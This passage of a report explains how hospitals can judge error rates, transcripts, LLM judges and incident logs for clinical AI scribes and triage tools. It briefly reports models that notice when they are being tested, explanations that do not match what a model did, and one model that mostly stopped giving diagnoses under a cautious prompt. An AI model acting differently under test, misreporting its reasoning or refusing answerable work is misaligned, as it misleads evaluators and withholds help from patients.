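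*CARE* (2026) studied a different automated screen for medical summaries, which caught between 83 and 95 per cent of the labelled hallucinations across five sets of documents. If Pieces' screen did as well on severe errors, the true rate would be at most about 1.2 times the reported one. If it caught only one severe error in ten, the true rate would be ten times the reported one. A buyer therefore needs to know the screen's catch rate to interpret the reported error rate.

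### How many clean checks a rare error requires

Suppose a supplier checks *n* outputs and finds no severe errors. If the true error rate is *p* and the outputs are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would happen only one time in 20:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For a small *p*, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so:

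p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the highest error rate that a clean test leaves reasonably plausible:

| Outputs checked, with no errors found | Upper bound on the error rate |
|---|---|
| 60 | 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 |

The first two rows match real studies. *Generative large language models in the clinical management of Alzheimer's disease*, a review of 11 studies, describes one that found no fabricated responses to 60 questions from carers. The model could still fabricate something in one answer out of 20. According to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026), hospital doctors gave detailed safety feedback on 100 AI-drafted discharge summaries and judged none of them likely to cause severe harm or death. That result is compatible with a dangerous error in three summaries in every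 100.

To support a claim of fewer than one severe error in 100,000 outputs, a supplier needs about 300,000 properly checked outputs with no severe errors. If the reviewers find one, the upper bound on the error rate rises to about 4.7 ÷ n, where n is the number of outputs checked, and the supplier needs roughly 470,000.

Reviewers also miss things. If they catch a share *c* of the errors, they will find them at a rate of c × p, and the requirement becomes:

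n ≈ 3 ÷ (c × p)

With *c* at 80 per cent and *p* at one in 100,000, this comes to 375,000 outputs.

The same reasoning applies to a committee that reads sample transcripts. If a failure occurs once in 500 conversations, the chance that 100 randomly chosen transcripts contain at least one is 1 − (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰, or 18 per cent, so the committee would most likely not see one. It would need to read about 1,500 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance that they include the failure, and its members would still have to notice it.

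Even if a claimed error rate of one in 100,000 is accurate, a company that produces enough text will make some errors. Pieces Technologies (2024) reports that it had generated more than 5.4 million summaries by September 2024. These would contain about 54 severe errors at exactly the advertised limit, and about 5,400 at the 2023 limit of one in 1,000. How many patients these errors would hurt depends on which ones the doctors reading the summaries noticed.

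### CREOLA, an error rate with its counts

Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) all worked for TORTUS, which sells a note-writing tool, but in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* they give their definitions and raw counts, so anyone can recalculate the rates. That kind of detail is missing for Pieces.

The researchers ran 18 experiments of 25 notes each, mostly using GPT-4 to write notes from transcripts of mock GP consultations. Between experiments they changed the instructions or the way the software processed the transcript. Two doctors checked every sentence of each note against the transcript for hallucinations, and every sentence of the transcript against the note for clinically relevant omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements. The doctors graded an error as major if, left uncorrected, it could change the patient's diagnosis or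 treatment. The study is usually called CREOLA, after the platform the doctors used.

| | Hallucinations | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences checked | 12,999 in the notes | 49,590 in the transcripts |
| Sentences with an error | 191 (1.47%) | 1,712 (3.45%) |
| Errors graded major | 84 (44%) | 286 (16.7%) |

Asgari and colleagues stress that a hallucination was more likely to be major than an omission. But omissions were much more common and accounted for more than three times as many major errors. A safety committee that asked only about hallucinations would therefore miss most of the major errors in these notes.

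The overall rates pool good and bad configurations, so they do not describe any one product. In one experiment, GPT-4 broke each transcript into separate facts and then wrote the note from them. The 25 notes contained 25 major hallucinations and 47 major omissions. The same model made 36 times as many major errors in this set-up as in the best one, which produced two major hallucinations and no major omissions. The pooled figures also seem to include an experiment in which clinicians wrote the notes themselves.

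The 25 notes contained no major omissions, but the exact upper bound on the rate of such omissions is 11 per cent. The researchers had also refined their instructions to the software over several rounds on the same consultations, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones.

They conclude that their best configurations made fewer errors than human note-takers, who made one error and four omissions per note in an earlier study. The comparison is rough because different people counted the errors and omissions in that study. In their own experiment, the clinicians' notes had slightly more hallucinations than the software's but fewer omissions, so neither was clearly safer.

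TORTUS paid its reviewers £5 a note. At that rate, having two doctors check each of 300,000 notes would cost £3 million before any senior review, so a company would understandably have software do most of the checking.

### How definitions move the number

A supplier and a critic could both quote the CREOLA counts honestly and seem to be describing different tools:

| What someone counts | Result |
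|---|---|
| Major hallucinations per note sentence | 0.65% |
| All hallucinations per note sentence | 1.47% |
| Major hallucinations per 100 notes | 19 |
| All hallucinations per 100 notes | 42 |
| Major hallucinations and omissions per 100 notes | 82 |

The rate per sentence looks low because each note has about 29 sentences, most of them harmless. Doctors sign whole notes, so a rate per note is more useful to a committee. *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization* (2026) similarly reports the percentage of summaries with unsupported content, with a 95 per cent confidence interval to show how uncertain the figure is.

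The choice of denominator lowers the omission rate even more. Asgari and colleagues divided omissions by all the sentences in the transcripts, including greetings and small talk that no note should contain. Their rate of 3.45 per cent amounts to almost four omissions per note.

A hallucination rate does not count omissions. In the discharge summary study, at a hospital unit staffed by Stanford University doctors, 2 per cent of the summaries contained hallucinations, 20 per cent inaccuracies and 25 per cent omissions. A supplier could advertise the 2 per cent figure even though at least a quarter of the summaries had something wrong. Omissions are also harder to screen for. To catch about 90 per cent of them, the screen in *CARE* had to flag between 26 and 72 per cent of the sentences in the source documents, and a doctor who has to reread most of the record saves little time.

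The number of hallucinations reported depends on how they are defined. *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a study from a Japanese hospital, found 19. Twelve of them mostly involved old information presented as current, such as how much help a patient had needed weeks earlier. A company that defined a hallucination as something absent from the record could leave out those 12 and report seven. But a therapist who relied on an outdated assessment might let a patient walk unaided too soon or keep him in bed unnecessarily.

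The severe error rate can depend on who grades the errors. Reiter (2025), in *defining hallucination is not straightforward*, contrasts a note that wrongly states that the patient was vomiting with one that wrongly states that his wife was. The first error could change his treatment, but the second probably won't. Many errors are less clear-cut. TORTUS's *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report* gives the example of a patient who takes paracetamol when needed but whose note records 500mg twice daily. One doctor might dismiss this as trivial because the dose is safe. Another might worry that a colleague will prescribe something stronger, believing that regular paracetamol has failed. If a company's own staff make these decisions, they can lower the severe error rate without changing the software, even if they grade honestly.

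**Before or after correction.** Suppliers increasingly use software to remove errors before a doctor sees the draft. Abridge, another maker of note-writing tools, does this. TORTUS's *Hardening The Shell* reports 193,410 detected hallucinations in more than 150,000 consultations, and an automatic system that removed 92.7 per cent of them. If these consultations were among the roughly 500,000 that the company had checked for hallucinations, about 30 per cent of the notes had at least one before correction. Roughly 14,000 hallucinations remained afterwards, in under 3 per cent of notes. The figure after correction matters more for patients if the hospital is buying the version with the correction system, but it covers only the errors that the software detected.

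Doctors' corrections can lower the error rate further. If a supplier counts only the errors left in signed notes, the rate depends on how carefully doctors check the notes as well as on how accurate the product is.

Staff can have a worse impression of a tool than its error rate suggests. In an Australian trial described by Lyrebird Health, a supplier, 47 per cent of staff who answered a survey had noticed a hallucination at least once, yet a small sample of notes scored 4.83 out of 5 for freedom from hallucinations. Both results can be true, because if one note in 160 contains a noticeable hallucination, a doctor who writes 100 notes has a 47 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

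Comparisons with human error need the same care. Pieces compared its error rate of one in 1,000 with studies in which as many as 10 per cent of patients' medical records contained serious factual errors. But a medical record can contain years of notes by dozens of people, so it has far more room for a mistake than a Pieces summary of about 150 words.

### When the calculation fails

The rule of three assumes that each checked output is an independent test, but hospital summaries often aren't independent. The first million from Pieces covered about 72,000 patients, an average of 14 summaries each, and D Magazine reports that the software updated a patient's summary every two minutes. If Monday's summary wrongly states that a patient takes a blood thinner, Tuesday's may well repeat the error. A patient with a simple history may have 14 clean summaries in a row. In the extreme case, where all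 of a patient's summaries are right or wrong together, a million clean summaries count as only 72,000 independent checks. The upper bound on the error rate is then one in 24,000, well above the advertised rate.

A standard correction covers the cases in between. If each patient has *m* summaries and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the effective number of checks is approximately:

Effective n = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

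With 14 summaries per patient and a within-patient correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is the number of summaries divided by 7.5. A supplier would then need about 2.25 million clean summaries to provide as much evidence as 300,000 independent ones.

The CREOLA study has a similar limit. A flyer from TORTUS describes it as a test on "450 simulated NHS consultations", but 450 was the number of notes, and the researchers reused a small set of consultations. The study compares instructions well, since each was tested on the same consultations, but it provides little evidence about unusual patients, strong accents or people who interrupt each other.

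Clean checks also lose much of their value when the supplier changes the model or its instructions, as the spread between TORTUS's configurations shows.

A large sample can also include few of the patients a committee is worried about. Suppose a supplier has 300,000 clean checks, but only 1 per cent come from intensive care. Those 3,000 checks give an upper bound of one serious error in 1,000, which is 100 times higher than the bound for the whole sample. A hospital buying the tool for intensive care should use the higher figure. The sample may also be unrepresentative if doctors choose which summaries to comment on, as they may have done in the discharge summary study, because the other summaries could be better or worse.

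Hospitals rarely need proof that the severe error rate is as low as one in 100,000, and a weaker claim is easier to use if it includes the counts behind it. Suppose a hospital expects to produce 20,000 summaries a year. The supplier reports that independent doctors checked 3,000 randomly chosen summaries, produced by the current version of the software for similar wards, and found no severe errors. If those doctors catch 80 per cent of severe errors, the upper bound on the rate is one in 800, or 25 severe errors a year in the hospital's drafts. If the hospital's own doctors also catch 80 per cent, up to five a year would stay in the record, and the committee can discuss whether to accept that.

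## What transcripts show and what they leave out

Every error rate depends on a person or a program judging which outputs are wrong. A committee with transcripts can do some of this judging itself. Its members may learn more about a tool from a few dozen well-chosen transcripts than from its scores, but a transcript can look complete when parts of the record are missing.

### What a stored transcript contains

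Products differ in what they keep. The fullest record of a single use would contain:

- the input, meaning the audio or typed messages and anything the software took from the patient's record
- any documents the software retrieved, such as a local antibiotic guideline
- the output, as the doctor or patient first saw it
- the clinician's edits, with times
- the version of the model and the instructions it ran under.

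A reviewer needs all of these to trace a fault to its cause. Suppose an assistant recommends too high a dose of an antibiotic. If it retrieved an old guideline, the hospital can replace the document. If it retrieved the right guideline and misquoted it, the supplier has to fix the software. Without the version number, nobody can tell whether last month's update has already solved the problem.

The edits show how staff use the drafts. If doctors sign most of them within five seconds and change nothing, they aren't checking those drafts, even though the drafts may be excellent.

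Reviewers should read the conversation before the note, because those who start with a fluent note tend to find it complete. They can list the allergies, drugs and warning signs in the conversation, then look for each of them in the note.

### Faults that appear only in the conversation

*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. She doesn't mention that it came on suddenly as she lifted a suitcase, peaked within seconds and was the worst of her life, and the tool doesn't ask. These symptoms are warning signs of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. The tool suggests a tension headache or migraine, and lists a haemorrhage as a possibility when prompted. It then advises that she doesn't need a lumbar puncture, which can detect such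 a bleed, and assigns her to routine follow-up.

The case would count as a success on a benchmark that checks whether the right diagnosis is on the list, but a doctor reading the transcript would soon see that the tool had not asked how quickly the pain came on.

The case is an illustration, but the pattern seems common. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a test with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. When the history was complete, the models identified 5.2 per cent of cases as not yet possible to decide. When the patient gave only a fifth of the information, this rose to just 13.8 per cent.

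A transcript also shows when the assistant gave its advice. Suppose a man mentions in his second message that his chest pain is spreading to his arm, but the assistant doesn't tell him to call an ambulance until its ninth reply. If only the final advice is scored, the assistant gets full marks, although the man may have lost ten minutes or left before the advice came. Scoring only the final advice also misses false reassurance. If a patient writes that her symptoms are probably just stress and the assistant agrees, she may ignore its later suggestion to see a doctor.

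*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a companion audit, *One note in three* (2026), which ran three commercial note-writing tools on the same 142 consultations. Two of the three tools wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. The false entries look routine, and only someone who knows the consultation took place by telephone can spot them.

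The audit found at least one verified failure in 31.3 per cent of 565 notes. The figure falls to 24.8 per cent excluding invented identity details and dates, which a linked patient record would have supplied. The largest group of failures was missing or wrong information about allergies and medication.

### Omissions and deleted recordings

If an AI scribe leaves an allergy out of the note, a reviewer can find the omission only by checking the note against the conversation. But NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, last edited in June 2026, allows an organisation to delete the audio and transcript once a clinician has signed off the summary, unless it needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy.

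NHS England also suggests what clinicians could tell patients, including "The recording will be deleted once I have checked that the notes are accurate." A trust that uses this wording unchanged has promised to delete the recordings it would need to find omissions. It can keep a sample of recordings under the exception, but it should change the wording to tell patients that it does.

Suppose a patient discovers a month later that her note omits her penicillin allergy. If the recording has been deleted, the trust cannot establish whether the tool dropped the allergy, the microphone failed to pick it up or she never mentioned it. A request for a copy of her data would pause deletion, but only if she made it before the recording was deleted. NHS England suggests that buyers ask how long a product keeps its audio, transcripts, user interactions and outputs. The committee should settle these retention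 periods before a pilot starts, because nobody can recover the recordings once they are deleted.

Keeping only the transcript is cheaper, but the software writes the transcript too and can make mistakes in it. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* compared six products and found that none consistently produced an error-free transcript or note, and that all six left out words or information. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation*, a review of how these tools work, reports that the software may also attribute a remark to the wrong speaker or keep a statement that the patient later corrected.

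Facts can also be lost when a patient speaks through an interpreter. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two tools on simulated consultations in which an interpreter made errors. When the interpreter left out something important, one tool's note lacked it in six of nine cases and the other's in seven of nine. Such a note would match the interpreter's words, so a reviewer would need the audio and an understanding of the patient's language to find the omission.

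A doctor's note is a poor substitute for a recording of the consultation. Fox and colleagues compared 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the same consultations and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave out some facts, but anyone who uses such notes as the correct answers will also treat their gaps as correct.

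Doctors can't reread every consultation, so suppliers increasingly use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's outputs. Fox and colleagues tested how well such judges find omissions by building 500 pairs of notes that differed by a single error. In 298 pairs, the flawed note lacked a fact from the conversation, and in the other 202 it contained something added or altered.

Eight judge designs were tested on pairs of notes, one correct and one flawed. They scored the flawed note lower in 79 to 94 per cent of pairs when it had added or altered content, but in only 50 to 63 per cent when it had an omission. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Fox and colleagues think the question "Is anything missing?" gives a model no text to check. Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the conversation and then looked for each one in the note, but the more sensitive of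 their two methods still caught only 36.9 per cent of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.2 per cent of the complete ones.

Physicians may not share this weakness. In an earlier study that Fox and colleagues cite, reviewing physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors. If a supplier quotes an omission rate from an LLM judge, the committee should ask how many planted omissions the judge found.

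### What happened next, and who chose the sample

A transcript usually ends with the software's answer or the signed note. Sivanathan and colleagues describe a study of a decision-support tool in 16 Kenyan clinics, where the tool made harmful recommendations in 7.8 per cent of encounters. Clinicians followed the harmful advice, wholly or partly, in 59 per cent of those cases, but follow-up found that no patient had suffered from it. A committee that saw only the tool's outputs would have known about the harmful advice, but not how often clinicians followed it or whether it hurt patients.

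A supplier that chooses which transcripts to share will naturally send conversations that went well. A random sample avoids that bias but can still miss difficult patients, because they may never have reached the tool. In one study, AMIE, Google's diagnostic chatbot, took histories from 100 urgent-care patients after clinic staff had decided that none of them needed emergency care. A committee could not learn from those transcripts how AMIE handles an emergency.

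In another study, of an autonomous primary care system, the headline result covered only the cases that passed a confidence filter. The system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3 per cent of those cases and in 87.0 per cent of the cases the filter excluded. Sivanathan and colleagues give both examples to show how evaluations leave out the patients who are hardest to treat.

The committee should therefore draw its own random sample. The sample will reveal common faults but will probably miss rare ones unless it includes thousands of conversations. The committee should also search the stored conversations for particular dangers, for instance by reading every one that mentions chest pain.

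Some products store a written explanation of how the model reached its answer. A model can produce a plausible explanation that does not match what it did, which can mislead a reviewer who reads it like a doctor's reasoning in the notes. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model explained one of its scores with a formula, the number of matched items divided by the total. The scoring instructions the model had drafted specified only a percentage, and nothing confirmed that it had done the division. Judging a tool by its advice to the patient is safer than judging it by its stated reasons.

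Test conversations may also differ from real ones, partly because some recent models notice that they are being tested.

### MATRIX, a test built from hazards

Developers have few real conversations to study before a product launches, so many generate their own, with one language model playing the patient and another judging the result. *MATRIX* (Lim, He and colleagues, 2025) shows how to do this starting from possible harms. Most of the researchers work at Ufonia, a company that makes conversational assistants for patients, or at the University of York.

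MATRIX tests assistants that take a patient's history. A clinician, a safety practitioner and AI developers first listed 17 things a patient might do, such as mentioning a warning sign or disputing the assistant's summary. They then listed 28 behaviours expected of the assistant in response. Finally, they used guide words to work out how each behaviour could go wrong, which gave 40 hazardous scenarios. For a warning sign, these include ignoring it, falsely reassuring the patient, and promising help that the assistant cannot provide.

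To test the judge, the researchers generated 80 safe conversations across ten specialties. They had OpenAI's o1 write two hazardous versions of each, making 240 conversations in all. Ten clinicians labelled 24 conversations each, spending about five minutes on each. Six language models labelled all 240 using the same criteria.

| | Hazardous conversations flagged | Safe conversations passed |
|---|---|---|
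| Clinicians | 95% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.9% | 84% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 80% | 95% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than the clinicians, but the test was probably easier than real work because o1 inserted the hazards deliberately, which may have made them more obvious than accidental ones. Only one clinician read each conversation, so the study cannot show how often two clinicians would have disagreed.

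Two thirds of the conversations were also hazardous. If only one in 100 were hazardous in real use, 10,000 conversations would include 100 hazardous ones. The judge would flag practically all of those and 16 per cent of the other 9,900, or 1,584, so about one flag in 17 would be correct. The judge would still be useful as a first screen, because clinicians would have to read only 1,684 conversations instead of 10,000.

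Some MATRIX hazards are omissions too, such as skipping a follow-up question. Its judge still did better than the ones Fox and colleagues tested, probably because MATRIX gives it a list of expected behaviours to look for.

Lim and colleagues then used the system to test five models, all from 2025 or earlier, in 2,100 simulated conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with 69 per cent of its conversations judged safe. It was also the judge, so another judge should check that ranking. The researchers had also compared the judge with clinicians on at most six of the experiment's 14 scenarios.

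The five models averaged 81 per cent for not claiming to be human but only 18 per cent for emergencies related to the patient's condition. The listed failures include giving emergency advice that isn't in the clinic's instructions, such as telling the patient to call an ambulance, so the low score does not mean the models ignored the other 82 per cent of emergencies. Someone would have to read the failed conversations to find out how many patients were falsely reassured and how many were needlessly told to call an ambulance.

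### Three tests of a simulated patient

A simulated patient may be too cooperative, or may never have a symptom that its designers didn't think of. Sivanathan and colleagues propose three tests before anyone relies on one:

- Face validity: the conversations look real, ideally to the point where clinicians who don't know which are simulated cannot tell.
- Distributional validity: rare and dangerous conditions appear as often, and in as many forms, as they do among real patients.
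- Predictive validity: a tool's results with simulated patients forecast its results with real ones.

MATRIX reports some evidence that its simulated patients seem realistic (face validity). Thirteen members of the public compared four pairs of conversations, each pair with one simulated and one real patient. In three pairs, most thought the simulated conversation was more realistic. But the participants disagreed about what a real patient sounds like, and they were not clinicians.

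MATRIX runs every scenario the same number of times, however often it occurs in practice. This is a sensible way to find faults, but the resulting percentages don't estimate how often patients would meet them. Lim and colleagues did not test predictive validity. Results from simulated and real users can differ a great deal. Bean and colleagues found that their simulated users failed to predict how well real people would do with the same models.

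Sivanathan and colleagues treat good results with simulated patients as a minimum requirement that does not justify deployment until the simulator has distributional and predictive validity. Bad results are useful before then. If an assistant ignores a simulated patient's crushing chest pain, the committee can ask the supplier to fix it without knowing how common such patients are.

### When a different judge gives a different answer

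*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (Afrasyab, 2026) used two judges to measure how much an instruction improved safety. The instruction told a model to list the evidence it had and the evidence it lacked, and to avoid a firm diagnosis or treatment if it didn't have enough. Four recent models each answered 300 questions with and without the instruction. An answer counted as unsafe if it was overconfident, for example if it gave a firm diagnosis based on too little information.

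With GPT-5.4-nano as the judge, the share of unsafe answers fell by 24.6 percentage points, from 49.3 to 24.7 per cent. When Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers by the same rules, the share fell by only 13.1 points, so a supplier could honestly quote either figure.

When the two judges disagreed, it was almost always because GPT-5.4-nano called an answer unsafe and Sonnet did not. Among 3,534 answers, GPT-5.4-nano alone flagged 1,147 as unsafe, while Sonnet alone flagged 15. Physicians reviewed some of the answers that only GPT-5.4-nano had flagged, without knowing how either judge had marked them, and agreed with Sonnet on all 46 that they could assess. In a separate set, GPT-5.4-nano flagged all six answers that most of the physicians considered unsafe, but also 45 per cent of the safe ones. It therefore seems useful for a first screen but not for estimating how common unsafe answers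 are.

The physicians were not perfectly reliable either. Afrasyab discarded one of three sets of ratings for the disputed answers. The physician who gave those ratings had called 87.8 per cent of the answers unsafe, mostly for nearly identical reasons, after calling only 5.8 per cent unsafe in another set.

The improvement was probably real, though its size is uncertain. When Afrasyab kept the same headings but added an instruction to commit to an answer, 79.8 per cent of the answers were unsafe, so GPT-5.4-nano was not rating answers as safe just because they had the headings.

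But the instruction also made some models much less useful. On cases with enough information for a diagnosis, the share of correct diagnoses fell from 80.3 to 50.3 per cent. GPT-5.5 fell by only two points, while Gemini 3.5 Flash fell from 75 to 17 per cent because it mostly declined to answer. A third language model marked these diagnoses and no clinician checked them, so the exact figures are provisional. Still, a committee that saw only the safety gain would not know that one of the four models had mostly stopped giving diagnoses.

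Error rates for notes can also depend on who or what checks them. *One note in three* describes a supplier's study in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 per cent of AI-written notes and unaided clinicians found them in 6.2 per cent.

### How good marks can hide a fatal omission

Some systems combine several judgements into one score. Clegg and colleagues, a York group that includes two of the MATRIX researchers, use an imaginary pre-operative clinic to explore the danger of this.

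Bleomycin is a chemotherapy drug that can leave the lungs indefinitely sensitive to high levels of oxygen. Anaesthetists routinely give patients extra oxygen during an operation. In someone who had bleomycin years earlier, this can cause severe and sometimes fatal lung scarring. Staff can miss the old prescription in a long record.

In the imaginary clinic, one language model plays the anaesthetist and lists the patient's risks. Others play specialists, such as a respiratory physician, and write their own lists. An LLM judge compares the anaesthetist's list with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100:

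| Measure | Marks |
|---|---|
| Coverage: the share of the specialist's risks that the anaesthetist also lists | 30 |
| Critical items: dangers that the designers have named in advance | 30 |
| Correctness and specificity | 20 |
| Order of priority | 10 |
| Recommended actions | 10 |

If the anaesthetist misses one critical item, that measure can earn at most 40 per cent of its marks. Suppose the respiratory specialist lists ten risks, including bleomycin. The anaesthetist lists the other nine and gets everything else right. Coverage then earns 27 marks, critical items earn 12 and the last three measures earn all 40:

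Score = (0.9 × 30) + (0.4 × 30) + 20 + 10 + 10 = 79

The system grades anything from 70 to 89 as "Medium", so a list that could lead to the patient's death would get a respectable grade. To prevent this, Clegg and colleagues add a rule that a major missed item caps the total at 69 and sends the case to a person. The rule works only in some circumstances:

| Situation | Weighted score | Final score | Result |
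|---|---|---|---|
| The specialist lists bleomycin, and it is a critical item | 79 | 69 | Human review |
| The specialist lists bleomycin, but it is not a critical item | 97 | 97 | "High", no review |
| The specialist misses bleomycin too | 100 | 100 | "High", no review |

The second situation could easily arise. The researchers had to shorten their lists of critical items, partly because the models handled long instructions poorly, and a designer shortening a list may well drop a rare drug. The third is plausible because the model playing the anaesthetist chooses which specialists to consult. If it overlooks the bleomycin, it has less reason to consult the respiratory physician. The model's perfect score for correctness covers only the risks it listed.

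Clegg and colleagues do not report how often their system missed anything, so their example shows how a combined score can fail but not how often it does. A committee that receives a combined score should also ask for the number of critical items missed, reported separately so that good marks elsewhere cannot offset it.

The York group also proposes using disagreement between judges to decide which cases a person should read. This is sensible but can leave people with many cases to read. Afrasyab's two judges disagreed on about a third of the answers, and the answer was safe in every dispute that physicians reviewed. A hospital could reduce the work by reviewing only disagreements about severe harms. It would also need to review a random sample of the cases where the judges agreed, because two models that both miss the bleomycin will not disagree.

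For a danger this specific, ordinary software could search the record for the drug's name and stop the process until an anaesthetist has reviewed the record. The search would miss a misspelling, or treatment at a hospital whose records it can't access, but staff could test it in an afternoon and would know exactly what it checks.

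## What hazard, incident and remediation logs prove

When a reviewer finds a dangerous omission in a transcript, somebody has to record it, get it fixed and check the fix. Hospitals and suppliers keep this history in logs. A long list of closed faults can show a committee that somebody was looking for faults, but it isn't enough to show that the supplier's product is now safe. That depends on what the entries contain and how many faults nobody has found.

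### What starts an entry

Take an invented case. At a hospital clinic, a patient mentions in passing that she once came out in a rash after taking amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The note-writing tool leaves this out and the doctor signs the note. Three weeks later another doctor prescribes penicillin, and a pharmacist who happens to ask about allergies stops the prescription. The case could appear in all three logs:

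| Log | What starts an entry | The entry in this case |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard log | Someone foresees a danger | The tool could omit an allergy, and a later prescriber could rely on the note |
| Incident log | Something happens | A pharmacist stopped a penicillin prescription for an allergic patient |
| Remediation log | Someone finds a fault to fix | The tool drops allergies that patients mention in passing |

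Entries in the hazard, incident and remediation logs should refer to one another. If an incident matches no entry in the hazard log, the people who wrote that log missed a danger. If it matches one, they may have underestimated how likely that hazard was.

A hazard log also needs dates, because an entry added after an incident is not evidence that anyone foresaw the hazard. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a standard for suppliers that took effect in July 2026, requires hazard logs to track each hazard through detection, evaluation, mitigation and monitoring, with timestamps or version control.

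### One dropped allergy, from report to closure

**Detection.** The pharmacist's report starts the process. The hospital should attach to it the recording or transcript, the draft as the doctor first saw it, the signed note and the software's version number. It should also look for other patients affected by the same problem. Suppose staff search the stored transcripts and find 600 mentions of an allergy. The draft omitted the allergy in 12 cases, and doctors restored it in 7 before signing.

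The hospital can now correct its hazard log. The example at the start of this report gave 20 defective notes a year. With one omission in 50 and doctors catching only seven out of 12, the figure is:

20,000 × 1/50 × 5/12 ≈ 167 defective notes a year

Twelve omissions are too few for a precise estimate, but the committee that accepted 20 a year should reconsider its decision.

The fault's grade should reflect what could plausibly have happened if the pharmacist hadn't asked, which is a severe allergic reaction. A hurried manager might grade it as minor because nobody was hurt. The entry should name the person who graded the fault and give the reasons.

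**Cause.** The supplier's engineers run the original consultation through the same version of the software 20 times, because a language model can produce a different note each time. The allergy is missing from 14 of the 20 notes. The transcript contains the rash and the amoxicillin, so the microphone and speech recognition worked. The engineers find that the tool was instructed to record the patient's answer to the allergy question, but the doctor never asked about allergies in this consultation. The entry should include the 20 outputs as well as the explanation.

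**Change.** The engineers add an instruction to record any reaction to a medicine. The log must include the old and new wording, the new version number, the approver's name and the date the new version reached the hospital.

If the engineers rerun the consultation once on the new version and the allergy appears, they have learned little, because the old version got it right in six of 20 runs. Five correct runs in a row would be much better evidence, because the old version would manage that only about 0.2 per cent of the time (0.3⁵). But even 100 correct runs would show only that the tool now handles this one consultation.

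Someone other than the engineer who made the change should close the log entry, after reading the test results. The hospital also has to correct the five signed notes that still omit an allergy, because those five patients remain at risk even if the supplier has correctly marked the software fault as closed.

### What fresh cases add to a retest

An engineer who has one failed consultation on the screen will naturally write a fix that suits it. The next patient may say that penicillin made her lips swell, or that her mother told her never to take it again. To find out whether the fix covers these, the supplier needs consultations that nobody used in designing it. It also needs consultations without any allergy, to see whether the new instruction has caused a different fault. Suppose the results are:

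| Test | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| The original consultation, 20 runs | Allergy missing in 14 | Missing in 0 |
| 300 fresh consultations with an allergy mentioned in passing | Missing in 24 | Missing in 9 |
| 300 fresh consultations with no allergy | False allergy in 1 | False allergy in 15 |

The first row alone would justify closing the entry. The second shows that the fix prevents only about five in eight omissions. The third shows that the tool now records a false allergy in 5 per cent of consultations without one, perhaps because it mistakes nausea from a diabetes drug for an allergic reaction. A false penicillin allergy can harm patients too, since a doctor may then choose a less effective antibiotic. Most consultations probably don't include an allergy, so the new version could well add more allergy errors to the records than the old one did.

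The supplier should rewrite the instruction and test it on a new set of cases, because its engineers have now seen these 600. Even if the new test found no omissions in 300 cases, the true rate could still be one in 100, by the rule of three.

### Why the number of entries says little

The number of entries in a log depends on much more than how faulty the tool is. Roughly:

Entries = uses × fault rate × share of faults noticed × share of those reported

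Compare two invented hospitals that each produce 40,000 notes a year:

| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Notes with a serious fault | 1 in 100 | 1 in 400 |
| Serious faults | 400 | 100 |
| Share noticed | 10% | 50% |
| Share of those reported | 10% | 40% |
| Entries in the log | 4 | 20 |

Hospital B has a quarter of Hospital A's faults but five times as many log entries. A committee that compared the number of entries would wrongly conclude that Hospital A was safer. It would make the same mistake if it took a rise in reports after staff training as a sign that the software was getting worse.

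The total also depends on what counts as an entry. The 12 dropped allergies could be logged as one fault or 12, and a supplier that logs them separately can report 12 closures after a single change. Some entries are closed because an engineer could not reproduce the fault or blamed the user, so a committee should ask how many closures involved a change and a retest. A closure rate of 98 per cent is not reassuring if the dropped allergies are among the 2 per cent still open.

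An empty log is especially hard to interpret, because people don't report errors they haven't noticed. In Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* (2026), Raj Ratwani, who directs a human factors centre at the American health system MedStar, describes simulations in which doctors answered patients' messages using AI drafts that contained an error. He says 75 per cent of the doctors missed it.

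Staff who notice a problem may not connect it with the AI. In the allergy example, the pharmacist sees a bad prescription and would probably report a prescribing error, because she has no reason to know that software wrote the note. MedStar lets staff mark an incident report as involving AI, but Ratwani calls this "a weak solution" because staff may not realize that AI was involved. Duke Health, which manages more than 100 algorithms, is introducing a similar flag. Clinicians there who understand AI also review some of the reports, which should help because they can look for a connection that the reporter missed.

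A hospital can measure what share of errors its staff report by having managers plant some in drafts during a training session. If staff report three of 20 planted errors, three entries in the real log may mean there were around 20 faults. Staff are probably more alert than usual during training, so the real number could be higher.

### Estimating the faults nobody has found

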